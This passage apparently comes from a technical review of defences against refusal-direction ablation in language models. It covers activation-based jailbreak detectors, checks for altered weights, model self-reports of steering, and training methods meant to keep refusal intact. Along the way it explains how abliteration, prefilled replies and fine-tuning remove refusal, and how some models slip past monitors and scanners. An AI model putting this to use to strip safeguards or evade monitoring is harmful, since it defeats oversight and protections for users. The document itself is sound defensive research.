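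SALO's advantage was largest in Mistral and against GCG, and small elsewhere. A false-alarm rate of 10% would be far too high for a busy service, though Hu and colleagues expect fewer false alarms on ordinary requests than on XSTest.

All four columns cover direct requests or prompt jailbreaks. Ablation in every layer also removes the refusal component at the earlier tokens, so SALO would lose that part of its evidence. But SALO takes complete activations as input, and may have learned to use other signs of harm that ablation leaves intact. Measuring how much of its accuracy would remain requires a test on an ablated model.

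*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) proposes a detector that relies more directly on the refusal direction. Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) computes the cosine similarity between the model's hidden states and the refusal direction for the last five tokens at each of three layers, which gives 15 numbers. It flags a prompt if these numbers are far from those of both typical harmless requests and typical harmful ones.

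It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together. For a single number, this is the distance from the average in standard deviations. In the running example, a score of 0 is 2 standard deviations from the harmless average and 6 from the harmful one, so the smaller distance is 2, which is not very unusual.

Fifteen such readings would be much stronger evidence. If they varied independently and each was 2 standard deviations from its harmless average, the total distance would be √(15 × 2²) = 7.7, while about 95% of harmless requests would lie within 5.0. Real readings from neighbouring tokens are correlated, which makes the difference smaller, but RTV might well detect that all 15 similarities had become zero. Derya and Sunar tested RTV only on prompt attacks, so this is a prediction.

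The test used 50 prompts for each of nine standard attacks on Llama 3 8B, with a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate. RTV detected every prompt from five of the attacks, including requests in Zulu and in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. It detected 88% of GCG prompts, 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR prompts.

Derya and Sunar attribute the poor result for PAIR to its natural wording, which keeps the activations close to those of harmless requests. RTV would also miss a PAIR prompt that looked like a plain harmful request, because it treats the harmful profile as normal and relies on the model to refuse. The second explanation fits Chua and colleagues' high refusal scores for PAIR better. RTV succeeds with Base64 attacks, but it might also flag harmless Base64 messages, which could look just as unusual.

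*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that does not use a fixed direction. At each layer, it measures how close a new prompt's activation is to its nearest harmless neighbours in a bank of reference prompts. A harmless prompt tends to stay among harmless neighbours throughout, while a jailbreak typically starts near harmful prompts and moves towards harmless ones in later layers.

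In Llama 2 7B, the detector caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. It flagged 2% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. Zhang and colleagues compared it with seven other defences on four models and ten attacks, and it had the best AUROC in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. Like SALO and RTV, it was tested only against prompt attacks.

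Attackers who design prompts to evade a known detector have almost completely defeated several earlier activation detectors. Their developers report that these three detectors still stopped most such attempts.

### Detectors that look for harm

Because models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, a detector can also measure harmfulness instead of refusal. Zhao and colleagues built one called Latent Guard. It takes the activation at the last token of the user's request, before the template tokens where the refusal signal forms, and checks whether it is closer to the activations of harmful or harmless requests.

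Latent Guard performed about as well as the separate classifier Llama Guard 3, or better. The difference was largest for requests that used persuasive language, where Zhao and colleagues report an accuracy of 75% for Latent Guard in a Qwen2 model and 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

Latent Guard also worked on models that had been attacked internally, by fine-tuning them to accept harmful requests. The fine-tuning had barely changed the models' representation of harm. Ablation should weaken Latent Guard more in models where the harmfulness and refusal directions overlap more. In Llama 2, where the cosine similarity between the two is about 0.1, the formula for a different direction gives only a small loss, with a harmful score of 6 falling to 5.4.

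Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report the largest test on altered weights in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained harmfulness probes on eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, then applied the probes, with unchanged thresholds, to 138 fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuning data were harmless, such as everyday instructions, programming tasks and medical questions. Compliance with harmful requests still rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 versions, and the most compliant version answered 91.7% of those requests.

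| Where the probe reads, in the 84 versions with weakened refusal | Harmful requests missed | Separation kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | At most 3% | 103% |
| Last token of the chat template | 39% (median) | 38% |

Separation here means the gap between the average harmful and harmless scores, divided by their typical spread. Fine-tuning left it intact at the end of the request. At the end of the template, where a refusal-direction monitor normally reads, the scores for harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, while the scores for harmless requests stayed where they were.

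There, the gap between the averages typically shrank to 53% of its original size, and the spread grew by a factor of 1.3. In the running example, the same changes would lower the average harmful score from 6 to 3.65 and raise its standard deviation from 1 to 1.3. About 31% of harmful requests would then fall below the threshold of 3, up from about 0.1%.

The probe at the end of the template still ranked requests well, with an AUROC of at least 0.981 in every version, so a lower threshold would have recovered most of the missed requests. Cao and colleagues cite a similar result for fine-tuning on harmful data. A company that fine-tunes a model and keeps the old threshold could therefore miss many of the requests its monitor used to catch, even without an attack. Probing at the end of the request instead of the template avoids this problem, at least for the kinds of request in this study.

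Detecting harm doesn't by itself stop the model from answering. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied prefilled replies in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. A monitor on the model's representation of harm caught all the harmful prompts under attack and flagged no harmless ones. Adding the harm direction to the activations restored refusal for 71% to 83% of harmful prompts at the best settings, but it also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of harmless ones. Letting the monitor block the reply would be better than using the same direction to push the model towards refusing.

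### Activation classifiers in deployed systems

Large AI companies began to describe activation monitoring in their own services in 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's system, in which a first stage that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal, the first stage can have a higher false alarm rate. The two-stage design cut computing overhead by a factor of 5.4 compared with a single classifier of similar robustness. Adding linear probes on the model's activations reduced the overhead further, and combining them with external classifiers worked better than using the classifiers alone. The research review *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had deployed systems that begin with a probe by January.

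According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Terra run with activation classifiers for sensitive subjects, which can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company added such classifiers to detect cyber abuse. They work alongside the model's trained refusals, other safety classifiers and later analysis of suspicious activity.

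A classifier for cyber abuse detects the subject of a request, so it can flag the request whether or not the model is likely to refuse. It could remain useful after someone removes the refusal direction if its weights depend little on that direction. If they depend on it more, ablation could push the scores of harmful requests below the threshold, even though the classifier still ranks them above harmless ones. A company could measure this effect by ablating the direction in a copy of its own model and running the same classifiers on the copy.

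## Checking whether the model itself has been altered

An edit to a model's weights changes how it processes harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so someone checking for alterations can choose the test prompts, whereas a request monitor has to judge whatever users send. The check can also run before the model serves any users. It can compare the weights with a trusted copy, compare the activations with a reference, or rely on the model to report interference.

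### Comparing files and weights

The simplest comparison uses a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. A company that recorded the hash of the original weights can therefore detect abliteration, fine-tuning or any other change to the stored file, but it can't tell from the hash what the change does.

Hash checks cause trouble with quantisation, which rounds the weights so that the model needs less memory. Rounding weights of 0.31 and 0.74 to 0.3 and 0.7 barely affects the model's behaviour, but it completely changes the file's hash.

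An outsider could repeat the quantisation and compare the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of quantised models and found that none recorded everything needed to do this. Different computers can also round slightly differently, so two conversions may not match even if nobody has tampered with the model. For four of the collections, Liu and Tsai used the published information to reproduce one of eight files exactly. They reproduced seven after adding two missing details, about the rounding and about which parts of the model keep more precision.

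Whoever quantises a model can sign the hash of the result. Liu and Tsai point out that the signature proves who made the file but not that the file is a faithful conversion of the original. A publisher can avoid the problem by releasing and signing its own quantised versions.

Hashing the stored file also misses directional ablation at run time and faults in memory, because neither changes the file.

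Someone who has both sets of weights can look at the difference between them. For a weight matrix W that someone has abliterated, the difference is

ΔW = r̂(r̂ᵀW)

Every column of ΔW is a multiple of r̂, whereas ordinary fine-tuning often spreads its changes over many directions. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, measures how concentrated the change is:

E = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

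The singular values, σ, are the sizes of the separate patterns that make up the change, listed from largest to smallest. E is 1 if the sizes are 3, 0 and 0, and 4/9, or 0.44, if they are 2, 2 and 1. A high E suggests a targeted edit, but some harmless fine-tuning also produces concentrated changes, and an edit that strengthens refusal can too.

### Comparing activations

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, describes a scanner that measures how clearly a model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. It uses 16 matched pairs, such as a question about building an explosive device at home and one about building a birdhouse. The scanner computes a direction from these prompts in the same way as the refusal direction, then measures the distance between the two groups along it in pooled standard deviations:

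separation = (m₁ − m₀) / √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average harmful and harmless scores, and s₁ and s₀ are their standard deviations. If harmful prompts average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and harmless prompts average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the separation is 5 / 0.79 = 6.3.

A model passes the first stage if its separation is above 3.5. A value between 2 and 3.5 produces a warning, and a value below 2 is critical. The second stage compares the model with a trusted version of itself. The two versions' directions must have a cosine similarity above 0.8, and their separations must differ by less than 20%.

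Messenger tested 14 model configurations with 1 to 9 billion parameters: seven ordinary chat models, two base models, two abliterated models and three that other people had fine-tuned to be "uncensored". Messenger also gave each one 20 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The results suggest four signatures, and the table shows one example of each.

| Signature | Example | Separation in the ordinary chat model | Separation in the example | Cosine with the original direction | Harmful compliance |
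|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | Base Llama 3.1 8B | 5.67 | 0.69 | Not given | 75% |
| Separation and direction both changed | Abliterated Llama 3.1 8B | 5.67 | 3.33 | 0.55 | 93% |
| Only the direction changed | Abliterated Gemma 2 9B | 4.66 | 4.54 | 0.83 on average | 100% |
| Neither changed much | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 5.67 | 5.45 | Described as intact | 97% |

The ordinary Gemma model complied with 5% of the requests and the ordinary Llama model with 57%. The high figure for Llama may partly reflect the scoring, which looked for refusal phrases near the start of each reply.

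The first two signatures are easy to detect. Separations were below 1 in the base models and below 1.4 in two models fine-tuned on data without refusals. The abliterated Llama model triggered a warning in the first stage and failed the second.

The abliterated Gemma model passed the first stage because its harmful and harmless activations were still far apart, though in a somewhat different direction. For example, if the difference between the average activations is (5, 0) before an edit and (4.2, 2.8) afterwards, its length is still about 5, but the cosine similarity between the old and new differences is only 0.83. The two abliterated models differ because their makers used different methods. Gemma 2's extra normalisation made the standard weight edit less effective.

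Messenger counts the Gemma model as caught by the second stage, but this depends on which layers the scanner checks. The average cosine of 0.83 and the change in separation of about 15% are both within the scanner's limits. The model fails only in layers where the cosine falls below 0.8, and the lowest cosine was 0.70.

The fine-tuned Llama model passed both stages. Its separation stayed above 4 in every layer Messenger examined, yet it complied with 19 of the 20 requests. The 97% figure seems to count a partial answer to the other request as half. The model's behavior fits Cao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can weaken refusal while leaving the model's representation of harm intact. Messenger suggests, but did not verify, that the training may have changed mainly the last layers or the choice of output words. Sending the model harmful requests would reveal the change immediately.

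To test the thresholds, Messenger left out one model at a time, reset the thresholds using the other 13, and classified the one left out. The scanner gave the expected label for 10 of the 14 models, or 71%. Two of the four errors were on the Gemma and Llama models that had passed the first stage. The other two errors are more defensible. In one, the scanner classed an ordinary Mistral model with a separation of only 1.39 as critical, but that model complied with 95% of the harmful requests. In the other, it classed the abliterated Llama model as critical instead of giving the expected warning.

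Across the 14 models, separation had a correlation of −0.546 with harmful compliance, so it accounts for about 30% of the variation. The correlation was weaker when Messenger compared only the models' rankings, and could then have been due to chance. Resampling the 16 pairs showed that the separations are also uncertain, with 95% intervals typically 3.4 wide, about as large as the passing threshold. Quantising Llama 3.1 8B to four bits per weight lowered its separation only from 5.67 to 5.42, so the scanner can tolerate a change that a hash check would flag.

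Hurtado tested the scanner on a larger set of 57 uncensored models and 37 with harmless modifications. On model families not used to set the thresholds, the first stage caught 35% of the uncensored models with a 6% false alarm rate, and the second caught 42% with a 20% false alarm rate.

Hurtado's own method combines E, the concentration of the weight change, with the ratio of the tested model's gap between activations on harmful and harmless prompts to the same gap in the trusted model. It caught 90% of the uncensored models and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 uploaded models were uncensored, it would catch about 45 of them and wrongly flag about 105 others, so a person would still need to review the results.

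The method works only if the reference is genuine, so Hurtado recommends a hash signed by the publisher or a record of the model's origin backed by secure hardware. Hurtado also showed that someone who controls the weights can make a model that passes the check and still answers harmful requests.

### Checking a model while it runs

A model can change after a company has checked its file. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) detects memory faults by regularly running a fixed test input through the model. It compares the numbers the model computes just before choosing a token with a stored record from the clean model. Any difference counts as a fault.

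With a 200-token test input, this method caught between 91% and 99.8% of single random bit flips, depending on the model, and added about 1% to 8% to the running time. Most of the missed flips affected the least significant bits of a weight. The method is less likely to miss several flips at once. If each of five flips had an independent 9% chance of escaping detection, all five would escape about six times in a million. In Llama 3.2 3B, the method caught every tested version of two published bit-flip jailbreaks, including the one by Coalson and colleagues.

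The same test should reveal edited weights or steering applied to every input, though Tahmasivand and colleagues tested only bit flips. It would miss an intervention active only during certain requests.

A customer can't run such a test inside a provider's machines, but can ask the provider for evidence about each reply. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest entries of the last layer's activation at regular intervals and compresses them to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A verifier runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and checks that the values agree, allowing for small numerical differences between graphics processors. This is much faster than generating the reply, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process its tokens together.

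TOPLOC detected every change of model or system prompt in the tests, including a short added instruction to praise tacos, and raised no false alarms. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC to audit work from untrusted computers. Cryptographic proofs would give stronger guarantees, but Ong and colleagues estimate that proving a single 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days.

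Ong and colleagues did not test abliteration or steering, and they warn that slight fine-tuning is much harder to detect than the substitution of a different model. Ablation might also be hard to detect on harmless requests, because it changes the model's predictions on them only slightly.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, report that TOPLOC's fixed threshold misses small changes such as quantisation. One of their own methods compares the chosen tokens instead. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed for their random choices, more than 98% of the tokens match exactly. Where they differ, the score is

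δ = z(verifier's token) − z(provider's token)

where z is the score that the trusted copy gives a token, including the shared random part. By averaging δ over 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model quantised to four bits from the original almost perfectly.

This approach should be especially sensitive to lost refusals. Suppose the trusted copy gives "I" a score of 9 and "Sure" a score of 2 after a harmful request. If the provider's reply begins with "Sure", δ is 7, whereas numerical noise would usually give a value near 0. Karvonen and colleagues did not test this case, but one harmful request might provide more evidence than hundreds of tokens of harmless text.

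Checking a random sample of replies works best when the alteration affects many of them. If an altered model writes 1,000 replies and the verifier checks 1% of all replies, the chance of checking none of the 1,000 is about 0.004%. If an insider alters the model for only 20 replies, the chance of checking none of the 20 is 82%.

### Asking the model

Some models can report changes to their own activations without special training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers told a model that they might insert a concept into its activations, then asked whether it detected one. The model sometimes answered correctly and named the concept.

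In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B reported 10.8% of inserted concepts and raised no false alarms. After the researchers removed its refusal direction, it reported 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of runs without an insertion. They think safety training had taught the model to deny having internal states. If the model had become more likely to answer "yes" in general, its false alarms would probably have risen more, although *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) notes that such a shift can explain apparent detection in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked about inserted concepts, so the result does not show that the model could tell its refusal direction was missing.

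In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to detect steering. For each of 500 concepts, they computed a vector by subtracting the average activation on neutral words from the activation on a prompt about the concept. They added the vector to the model's activations and fine-tuned the model to report the injection and name the concept. Other training examples contained random noise, no injection, or a prompt that suggested the wrong concept. Half of the training data were ordinary instructions, to preserve the models' general abilities.

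On 121 new concepts, detection ranged from 43.3% in Llama 3 8B to 95.5% in Qwen 2.5 32B, compared with at most 8.1% before training. None of the models raised a false alarm in the main test, although it included only 125 runs without an injection. The Gemma model detected most vectors that pointed roughly the same way as its training vectors, but almost none that pointed elsewhere. It might therefore miss steering along the refusal direction. The researchers did not test ablation.

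Detecting the steering did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions. In all five, the steering succeeded more often after the detection training, by 4 to 25 percentage points, partly because strong steering made the original models produce garbled text, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

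The training also weakened refusal. Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23% without any steering. When the researchers steered it towards compliance, the trained version's compliance rate was 32 to 36 percentage points higher than the original's at every steering strength. The training reduced general ability too, most severely in Gemma 2 9B, whose score on arithmetic word problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. A company that trained a model this way could reduce its safety more than the warnings would improve it.

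A model can occasionally correct itself during steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models off topic and found that Llama 3.3 70B explicitly stopped and restarted its answer in 3.8% of cases, far too few to serve as a defence.

Models report interference even less often when nobody asks about it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", while 19 open models were writing their replies. Cetoli measured surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token it produced. All 19 models had higher average surprisal after a replacement than in normal replies, by 0.06 to 0.54. The largest increase means the tokens were typically about 1.7 times less probable.

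Between 1% and 46% of replies remarked on the odd word, depending on the model. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been substituted. When replies did remark on the word, the explanation given was usually a typo, a joke by the model or a mistake in the user's question.

Higher surprisal is weak evidence that a model has detected tampering, because a misplaced word makes the text after it harder to predict no matter who put it there. Cetoli also changed the text instead of the activations and did not train the models to look for changes, so the results do not contradict those of Fonseca Rivera and Africa. But they suggest that a company should not expect an ordinary model to report tampering unprompted.

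### Who can use each check

The table shows what each check would probably detect. Several entries are inferences from how the check works, because the researchers did not test it against every kind of attack.

| Check | Abliterated file | Steering or ablation at run time | Memory faults | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the stored file | Yes | No | No | The publisher's hash for that exact version |
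| Weight comparison | Usually | No | Only if it reads the weights in memory | Both sets of weights |
| Activation comparison | Often | If it runs on the live system | Uncertain | Access to activations and a trusted reference |
| Fixed test input | If the stored record is from the original model | If the intervention affects the test | Nearly always | Access to the running model |
| Replay on a trusted copy | Probably | Probably, for the replies checked | Probably | The replies, a trusted copy and usually the provider's cooperation |
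| Asking the model | Unknown | Sometimes, for added vectors | Unknown | A way to send it questions |

A company that hosts its own model can use all of these checks, but should keep the reference data and the results under separate control, as it would with a monitor's records. A platform that distributes open-weight models can check hashes and scan uploads, then label or remove suspicious models.

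Customers have fewer options. If a provider serves an open-weight model, a customer with a trusted copy can replay some of the provider's replies on that copy. Karvonen and colleagues did this with several providers of Llama 3.1 8B, using requests for which the program always picks the most probable token, so they didn't need a shared seed. With a closed model, only the company or an auditor with access to the weights can do this.

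Nobody can force someone who runs a downloaded model to use these checks, and that person may have chosen the model because it no longer refuses.

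## Whether refusal can be trained to survive removal of the direction

The developer of an open-weight model can't control downloaded copies, but can prepare the model before release so that it keeps refusing after someone removes the refusal direction. Researchers have tried changing how refusals are worded, training the model with the direction already removed, and making the direction harder to find.

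### Why refusal is so concentrated

Safety training covers many kinds of harmful request, yet one direction matters a great deal for refusing all of them. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, attributes this to the refusals in the training data, which often open with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry".

Training on a refusal raises the probability of its first token. At the last layer, this pushes the activation in the direction

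w_r − (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)

Each w is the vector the model compares with the activation to score one token, r is the refusal's first token, and each p is the probability the model currently gives a token.

Suppose the vocabulary is "I", "Unfortunately" and "Sure", with vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Training on a refusal that begins with "I" pushes the activation along (0.9, −0.1, −0.8), and training on one that begins with "Unfortunately" pushes it along (−0.1, 0.9, −0.8). The cosine similarity of the two pushes is only 0.32. If every refusal began with "I", the pushes would have nearly the same direction, whatever the requests were about.

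Labunets checked this in OLMo 2 1B by taking one small training step at a time and measuring how the activations moved. Steps towards refusals moved the average activation along the refusal direction, and steps towards compliant or random replies moved it the opposite way.

Stable rank measures how many directions a set of vectors effectively uses. If the vectors form the rows of a matrix with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, then

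stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

This is 1 divided by Hurtado's measure of concentration, E, so vectors that all lie along one direction have a stable rank of 1.

Labunets applies the measure to the first tokens of N refusals. The target matrix has a row for each refusal and a column for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 where the refusal begins with that token and 0 elsewhere. If c refusals begin with a given token, that token's column contributes a singular value of √c. The squares of all the singular values add up to N, so

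stable rank = N / (number of refusals that begin with the commonest token)

If all 100 refusals start with the same token, the stable rank is 100 / 100 = 1. If they split evenly over four tokens, it is 100 / 25 = 4. A few unusual openings raise the stable rank only slightly. With 70 refusals on one token and 10 on each of three others, it is 100 / 70, or about 1.4.

The lemma describes the training targets, and the activations need not follow them exactly. In the example above, both refusals also push away from "Sure", so the pushes are more alike than the targets. Labunets therefore measured the activations, subtracting the average harmless activation from each harmful one. For sets of 60 requests, the stable rank of these differences was between about 1 and 3. Sets whose recorded refusals began in more varied ways had a higher stable rank, and ablation weakened refusal less in those sets.

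To test cause and effect, Labunets fine-tuned versions of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening tokens, each used equally often, and compared the versions at the first point in training where each refused at least 60% of the questions. Versions with more openings had a higher stable rank, and ablation removed less of their refusal. Across all of training, the largest drop in the refusal rate from ablation was 55 percentage points (22 questions) with eight openings and 37.5 points (15 questions) with 16.

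This case study covers a single model with a billion parameters, tested in English. The attacker removed only one direction, computed from the same prompts used for testing. Removing several directions often suppresses refusal better than removing one, so varied openings may only force an attacker to remove more directions. Labunets doubts that varied openings would be a complete defence.

### Longer refusals

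In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) changed the whole refusal instead of its first word. They had GPT-4o reply to 4,289 harmful requests, and each reply contained a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical explanation. They added 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers and fine-tuned three small models on the mixture.

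The table shows the percentage of 550 harmful questions that each model refused.

| Model | Original | Original, abliterated | Longer refusals | Longer refusals, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 96.7 |

A model trained this way starts by describing the topic, so the first word of its reply no longer determines whether it will refuse. Abliteration also left the activations for harmful and harmless requests further apart than in the original model. In the smallest Qwen model, abliteration reduced the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of request by 38% before the new training and by 13% after it.

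The training lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Abliteration then lowered them more than usual, from 46.4 to 41.8 for Llama and from 59.6 to 54.4 for the smallest Qwen model. Abu Shairah and colleagues infer that refusal had become more entangled with the model's other abilities. Some of the abliterated models' replies were incoherent, and a judge that looks for unsafe content can count those as refusals. But 89% of Llama's replies were coherent, so incoherence could explain only a small part of the result.

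The attacker in these tests tried every candidate direction and kept the one that reduced refusal most without ruining the model's output. This is a fair version of the standard attack, but it wasn't designed for the new refusal format. The defence also makes every refusal longer, and the overview it gives of a dangerous topic must itself be safe.

### Defences against fine-tuning

Two other defences aim to stop attackers from fine-tuning refusal away. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and teaches the model to prefer refusing even after them. SEAM tries to make a model deteriorate under harmful fine-tuning by training its weights so that the gradients for harmful and ordinary answers point in opposing directions. Each step that improves harmful answers then makes ordinary answers worse.

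Abliteration doesn't follow either gradient. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested it on versions of Llama 3.1 8B, along with a fixed prefilled opening. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on BeaverTails, another public collection of harmful requests.

| Defence | No attack | Prefilled reply | Abliteration | Both |
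|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |

The abliteration figures count an attack as successful if any of 96 versions of the model, each edited with a different setting, gives a harmful reply to the request. Someone who shares an edited model normally has to pick one version. When Kuo and colleagues picked a single setting using other requests, abliteration succeeded on 58% of requests with SEAM and on 6% with TAR, barely more than the 5% with no attack. With ten settings, the rates were 70% and 15%.

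TAR did less well on other requests. Without protection, abliteration succeeded on 97% of requests in both AdvBench and HarmBench. With SEAM, it succeeded on 96% and 93% respectively. The paper gives two figures for TAR on each benchmark, 62% and 68% on AdvBench and 33% and 77% on HarmBench. If the higher figure is correct, TAR's protection on HarmBench is modest.

TAR also reduced the model's usefulness much more than SEAM did. The unprotected model scored 68.0% on MMLU, compared with 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. TAR's low success rates may therefore be partly due to the model answering everything less well. Both defences made the model refuse about 2.5% of ordinary instructions, up from 0.1%.

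### Training with the direction removed

A more direct approach is to remove the refusal direction during training and reward the model for refusing anyway. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) describes one such method, ReFAT, which recomputes the direction every four training steps from 32 harmful and harmless instructions.

A small example shows why it matters to recompute the direction after training. Suppose a model's activations are (0, 0) for harmless requests and (5, 0) for harmful ones, and training removes only the first entry. The model could learn to produce (5, 5) for harmful requests and to refuse when either entry is high. Removing the first entry then leaves (0, 5), so the model still refuses. But an attacker who computes the direction from the trained model finds (0.71, 0.71). Removing that direction leaves (0, 0), the same as for a harmless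 request, so the model no longer refuses.

The model would be safer if half of the harmful requests produced (5, 5) and the other half (5, −5). The difference between the harmful and harmless averages would then be (5, 0). Ablating that direction would leave 5 or −5 in the second entry, and later layers could produce a refusal from either value. An attacker who removed both directions would still succeed.

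Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, made a different choice in their method, DeepRefusal. They tried updating the direction during training but found the new directions unstable, so they computed one beforehand and kept it. They remove it at random:

x′ = x − q m r̂(r̂ · x)

Here q is 1 or 0 for a whole layer, and m is 1 or 0 for each token in that layer. If each has a 50% chance of being 1, the method ablates a quarter of the activations on average. The model has to learn to refuse using what remains. Some training examples also start with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model learns to break off and refuse.

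Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal lowered attack success rates by about 95% across four model families and six attacks, with little loss of ability. The reduction is relative, so a rate of 80% would fall to about 4%. They leave fine-tuning attacks out of scope.

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant training (ART), which can be added to TAR or SEAM. At intervals during training, ART finds the layer whose abliteration most helps the model produce harmful answers. It then changes the weights so that the abliterated model becomes worse at producing them, while the intact model keeps refusing. The table shows its effect on Gemma 3 1B, again with BeaverTails.

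| Defence | Abliteration succeeds, without ART | With ART | Ordinary instructions refused, without ART | With ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 49% | 0.0% | 11.0% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% | 13.5% | 5.0% |

ART reduced the success of abliteration in every case but never came close to stopping it. Used alone, it also made the model refuse one in nine ordinary instructions.

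In Llama 3.1 8B, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65% but had no effect on fine-tuning, which succeeded on about 77% of requests with or without it. With TAR and ART together, abliteration succeeded on 67% of requests and fine-tuning on 43%. Kuo and colleagues used a different judge for this test than for their main test. Against TAR alone, abliteration succeeded on 83% of requests with this judge, compared with 26% in the main test.

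### Hiding the direction

An attacker has to find the refusal direction before removing it. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, tries to prevent this with a weight edit and no further training. The method, AMRA, finds the directions that distinguish harmful from harmless requests in the output of a step and replaces each with a small random vector, its alias. With one direction r̂ and alias a, a step's output y becomes

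y′ = y + (r̂ · y)(a − r̂)

If r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), a = (0, 0, 0.1) and y = (3, 4, 2), the component of y along r̂ is 5. The first set of edits removes this component and adds 0.5 to the third coordinate, so the output becomes (0, 0, 2.5). A second set of edits adjusts the later weights so that they respond to the altered output roughly as they did to the original.

Truong measured refusal with a score that is higher when the model is more inclined to refuse. It is not a percentage.

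| Model | Refusal before attack | After attack | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0 | 5.7 | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3 8B with AMRA | 10.2 | 7.8 | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.1 | −16.0 | 74.1% | 56.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B with AMRA | 7.2 | −1.3 | 69.3% | 33.6% |

The attack had only a moderate effect on the unprotected Llama model, so the Llama result is little evidence of how well AMRA would work against a stronger attack. In Gemma, AMRA prevented most of the damage to refusal but reduced the model's score on arithmetic problems by two-fifths. Truong also points out that the edit is useless if an attacker can get the unprotected weights, so a developer would have to apply it before the first release.

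*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes another weight edit, which plants a strong false signal so that the attacker finds and removes it and leaves the real refusal mechanism in place. This can make the model refuse harmless requests, but a further edit reduces those refusals.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, train the model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction. The quantity they reduce is

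d = (m₁ − m₀)² / (s₁² + s₀²)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average harmful and harmless scores along the direction, and s₁ and s₀ are their standard deviations. Other parts of the training objective make the model keep its original refusals and ordinary answers. It then has to base its refusals on something that the difference between the averages doesn't capture.

This kind of defence could interfere with detection. If training moved the harmful average in the earlier monitoring example from 6 to 2 and left the spread unchanged, d would fall from 20 to 0.8. A monitor with a threshold of 3 would then miss about 84% of harmful requests, although the model would still refuse them. Messenger's scanner would calculate a separation of about 1.3 and class this well-defended model as critical.

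### The same attacks on several defences

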